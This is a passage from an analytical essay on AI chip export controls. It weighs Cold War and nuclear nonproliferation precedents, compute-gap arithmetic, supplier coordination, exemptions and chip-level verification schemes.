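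The evidence on detection is mixed. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so inspectors could cover most of it by dealing with those companies. But American officials worry more about the chips those companies do not own. Hatz reports that even supporters of the uranium comparison accept that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they give off no radiation.

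### CoCom as a rival precedent

CoCom may be a better guide for AI chip controls than the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The United States and its allies set up CoCom in 1949 to keep military and dual-use technology, including computers, from the Soviet bloc, and closed it in 1994. Its purpose was to hold back a rival superpower, which is also the main purpose of the chip controls.

Experts still disagree about how well it worked. Lind and Mastanduno (2025), in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, cite two official estimates. In 1978 Maurice Mountain, who directed export controls at the US Defense Department, thought controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. The department later calculated that Soviet acquisitions had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years a decade later. These figures are hard to reconcile, since Mountain's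 estimate is at most half the department's figure for about the same time. Mountain also had an incentive to credit the controls because he ran them.

The Soviet Union found ways around CoCom's controls. By the early 1980s, the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, had about 1,000 agents working to steal foreign technology. Toshiba Machine of Japan and a Norwegian state company sold the Soviet Union milling machines that it used to make quieter submarine propellers. Galeev and Sastry, in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, add that CoCom could not track goods after they left the factory, and that the United States was the only one of its 17 members to control re-exports.

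The Soviet Union used much of this technology badly. Galeev and Sastry describe a truck factory, the state tourism agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee all pursuing the same IBM computer. Lind and Mastanduno stress that by the time Soviet engineers finished copying Western chip plants, the technology had advanced.

Lind and Mastanduno expect today's controls to work less well than CoCom's did, because Chinese companies are much better than Soviet ones were at using foreign technology and because China trades far more with America's allies. The Soviet bloc accounted for at most a tenth of CoCom members' trade, while China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The trade argument is persuasive, but their evidence that China is already escaping the controls is weaker. It includes a Huawei phone chip and DeepSeek's models, neither of which shows that China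 can make AI chips in the numbers it needs.

### A fixed target and a moving one

A first nuclear weapon needs about as much enriched uranium as it did decades ago, and a state that masters an old centrifuge can enrich enough of it no matter how good other countries' machines have become. Even a crude bomb changes how other governments treat the state that has it.

A lead in AI is a moving target. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Suppose that a country always gets as much new computing power as the leader got two years earlier:

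gap = 2.5² ≈ 6.3

The leader would get about six times as much as the follower. The follower could make steady progress, and even match the leader's older chips exactly, without narrowing that ratio. To catch up, it would have to grow faster than 2.5 times a year. If the leader stopped growing, the follower would catch up in two years.

The growth rate is uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that it was roughly sixfold a year in 2023, which would turn a two-year lag into a 36-fold gap. It also sees signs that growth has slowed further since 2024, though they are not statistically significant. If growth fell to twofold a year, the same lag would produce only a fourfold gap.

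The size of the gap also depends on what is measured. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest AI data centre doubles every seven months, so a two-year lag means a gap of about 11 times. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the computing power used to train the most demanding models has grown about fivefold a year, which would make the gap about 25 times.

China's actual lag in AI computing power is close to two years. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72 percent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself. At the current growth rate, that roughly sevenfold gap equals a lag of a little over two years. The shares rely on customs records, so they may miss smuggled chips, and they do not show who rents computing power in other countries. Chinese models have trailed American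 ones by only about seven months on average, which is less than the lag in computing power.

### When a dangerous ability is the target

Chip controls may also aim to keep others from reaching a fixed level of AI capability. A government might worry more about whether a hostile group can train a model good enough to help design a biological weapon than about who has the best model. Researchers keep finding ways to train a model of given ability with less computing power, so that level gets easier to reach.

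*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that training methods become about three times more efficient each year. On that estimate, a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 in 2024. Hardware also gets about 1.3 times cheaper each year. Export controls can keep a buyer from getting the better hardware, but they do little to stop the buyer from using published training methods.

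The limit on renting to Chinese companies, about 758 H100s for each foreign data centre, shows how a fixed threshold loses its effect. Suppose that training a dangerous model in a given time takes 10,000 H100s today. The time until 758 would be enough is:

years = log(10,000 ÷ 758) ÷ log(yearly improvement)

Barnett cites estimates of the yearly improvement from three to 60 times, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives two to six times.

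| Yearly fall in computing power needed | Years until 758 H100s are enough |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.7 |
| 3 times | 2.3 |
| 6 times | 1.4 |
| 60 times | 0.6 |

The middle of this range has the most support. A 2024 study found that the computing power needed halved every eight months, which means it fell by a factor of 2.8 a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined results from 38 tests of AI models and found a higher rate, but one broadly consistent with earlier work.

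A developer with few chips may benefit less than these figures imply. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 could have come from adopting the transformer, a new type of network, and from finding a better balance between a model's size and the amount of text it learns from. The gains from both changes depended on scale. If small developers gain less, a limit on computing power will remain effective for longer than the table suggests.

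Better training methods also help the developers who spend the most. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish an "access effect", which lets more people train a model of a given ability, from a "performance effect", which lets the biggest spenders train better models. The biggest spenders will therefore usually discover a dangerous ability first and have some time to prepare before others reach it. But their lead matters less on tasks where, past some point, a better model is no more useful.

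Chip controls have another weakness with no close nuclear equivalent. According to Barnett, a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on only a few, and the largest openly available models are about one terabyte in size. Khan's customers got bomb designs as computer files but still had to enrich uranium, whereas someone who obtains a finished model needs only enough chips to run it.

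Chip controls are therefore better suited to preserving a lead than to permanently denying others a particular capability. They delay others from reaching that capability, much as the nuclear controls did.

### A standing forum for suppliers

Pakistan and Iraq bought dual-use goods in Europe during the long gap in the Nuclear Suppliers Group's meetings, which suggests that chip suppliers should meet regularly. The United States instead negotiates with each government separately. Lind and Mastanduno point out that Chinese companies have used the time between an American announcement and the matching foreign rules to stock up. A forum of suppliers could at least agree on a common date for new rules to take effect.

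The Wassenaar Arrangement, CoCom's looser successor, is poorly suited to controlling AI chips. It includes Russia, decides by consensus and is not allowed to target any particular country. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* says that adding an item to its lists can take up to three years. If sales of computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, they would increase almost sixteenfold in three years.

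*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" that would build on existing export controls, and lists the Nuclear Suppliers Group among comparable arrangements. Kevin Wolf and Emily Weinstein have called for a successor to CoCom that would target Russia, China and other authoritarian states.

Lind and Mastanduno oppose a new CoCom because it would force allies to choose publicly between the United States and China. South Korea might refuse to join, and the United States might then threaten South Korean companies. The allies also have weaker laws than the United States. According to CSIS, the European Union has no equivalent of the American list of restricted companies and has to use sanctions instead.

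These objections apply more to a large formal body than to regular meetings. The United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could share information about refused sales and coordinate their rules without a treaty that names China. One reluctant government could still hold back the rest, as France did in 1975, but the others would learn of its objections before a rule took effect.

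### Controls on parts and tools

Suppliers adopted the dual-use list because Iraq had used uncontrolled goods to build controlled equipment. American officials had reached a similar view about the Soviet Union by 1976, when the Bucy Report argued that design and manufacturing know-how mattered more than finished products. The chip trade supports the lesson that controls should cover what is needed to make a product, because a shortage of memory limits Huawei's output even though the company can design its own chips.

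It is difficult to know how far controls should extend. The United States kept pressing for controls on personal computers in the 1980s, when shops around the world sold them. Broad rules also encourage foreign companies to avoid American parts. Lind and Mastanduno say that such rules cut American firms' share of the world satellite market from 63 percent in 1998 to 41 percent in 2005. In *H200*, an essay critical of chip controls, Lewis argues that tighter rules after the Soviet submarine affair drove American machine-tool companies out of business. Foreign competition may explain part of both declines.

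A control on a tool is most useful when few companies make it and it has few other uses. The most advanced lithography machines meet both conditions. Controls on older machines are less useful because those machines also make ordinary chips for cars and household appliances. Even controls on the advanced machines will become less useful if Chinese companies learn to build their own.

### The spread of exemptions

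After the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India, China found it easier to defend selling reactors to Pakistan. CoCom made many more exceptions, reaching thousands a year in the 1970s. One allowed an American company, Bryant Grinder, to sell the Soviet Union machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably improved the guidance of Soviet missiles. As the United States asked for more exceptions, so did its allies. Toshiba refused the Soviet order for milling machines until it learned that French firms were breaking the rules by selling similar equipment.

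The chip controls already have exemptions of their own. The United States gave TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix waivers to supply their factories in China. In the summer of 2025 it again allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 and chip-design software to China, reportedly in return for Chinese concessions on critical minerals. It has since licensed sales of the H200. American officials who ask the Dutch government to block another ASML sale to China now have to explain why Nvidia may sell there.

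An exemption for chips is easier to reverse than India's nuclear exemption, because BIS can change its licensing policy by itself. Chips also lose their importance quickly, whereas a reactor can make plutonium for decades. If sales keep growing at the current rate, a shipment equal to 5 percent of a year's world sales would equal only 0.8 percent of annual sales two years later.

Some exemptions may do more good than harm. Lind and Mastanduno say the waivers for Taiwanese and Korean companies put supplier unity ahead of strict enforcement. The case for exempting chipmaking machines is weaker, because the machines can keep producing new chips for years.

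### Delay and how to use it

As with nuclear controls, the value of a delay depends on how governments use it. AI Frontiers accepts that export controls give a country time before its competitors catch up. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that controls on chips and hardware will not by themselves prevent China from further developing advanced AI. That is probably true, but a delay can be useful even if China eventually succeeds.

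The best use of the time depends on the goal. To preserve a lead, American companies have to keep improving their own chips and models. Governments preparing for a fixed danger need defences in place before others can train models that pose it. Pilz and colleagues suggest using the leading models to find and fix weaknesses in software before attackers with weaker models can exploit them. They warn that a similar approach may not work in biotechnology, where attack may be much easier than defence.

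A delay that nobody can measure is hard to plan around. In the example above, the delay could last from about eight months to nearly four years. Political attention may also move elsewhere, as it did with Pakistan in the 1980s. A leader that feels safely ahead may use the time to build more dangerous models instead of better defences.

Barnett concludes from this uncertainty that governments should act early, because they may not recognise when they lose the ability to restrain AI. His argument is stronger for precautions that impose little burden, such as recording where chips go, than for burdensome ones. A government also needs some evidence that a burdensome precaution is causing a delay.

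### Access in return for verification

The nuclear regime offered supply in return for inspections, whereas the chip controls have mostly withheld supply. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the chip controls depend on officials being able to check who uses a chip after the sale and detect its diversion through other countries, but provide no way to do either.

rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, a proposal by Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, comes closer to the nuclear bargain. Under the worldwide rule that BIS later abandoned, a firm in a partly restricted country could have received the equivalent of about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. Burga would have cut this to 200 in countries where he thought smuggling was likely, but kept the higher limit for chips with approved security features. These would begin with location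 checks and could later include a licence built into the chip, which would slow the chip down if it expired.

A smuggler would have needed 500 companies instead of 59 to obtain 100,000 H100s under the lower limit. That is still possible, since a shell company may cost only a few thousand dollars, but using more companies gives investigators more chances to notice the smuggling. BIS could attach similar conditions to the licences it now requires for countries such as Malaysia.

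Burga would not offer this bargain to China, because a determined government might defeat the security features. This seriously limits the nuclear comparison, since the bargain would make trade with Malaysia or Singapore safer but would not open China's data centres to inspectors. A location check also shows only where a chip is. An inspector who finds a reactor's fuel in place learns something about how the owner uses it, but a chip can switch from a permitted task to a forbidden one within seconds without leaving the building.

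An agreement with China would have to look fair to both sides. Hatz describes how the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of nuclear technology, failed after the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. One of the works she reviews argues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading further.

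China would have a similar reason to reject inspections that applied only to its own chips. Barnett's plan would therefore have each side verify the other's data centres, although he expects governments to resist opening military sites. Since most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States, American data centres would need most of the inspections.
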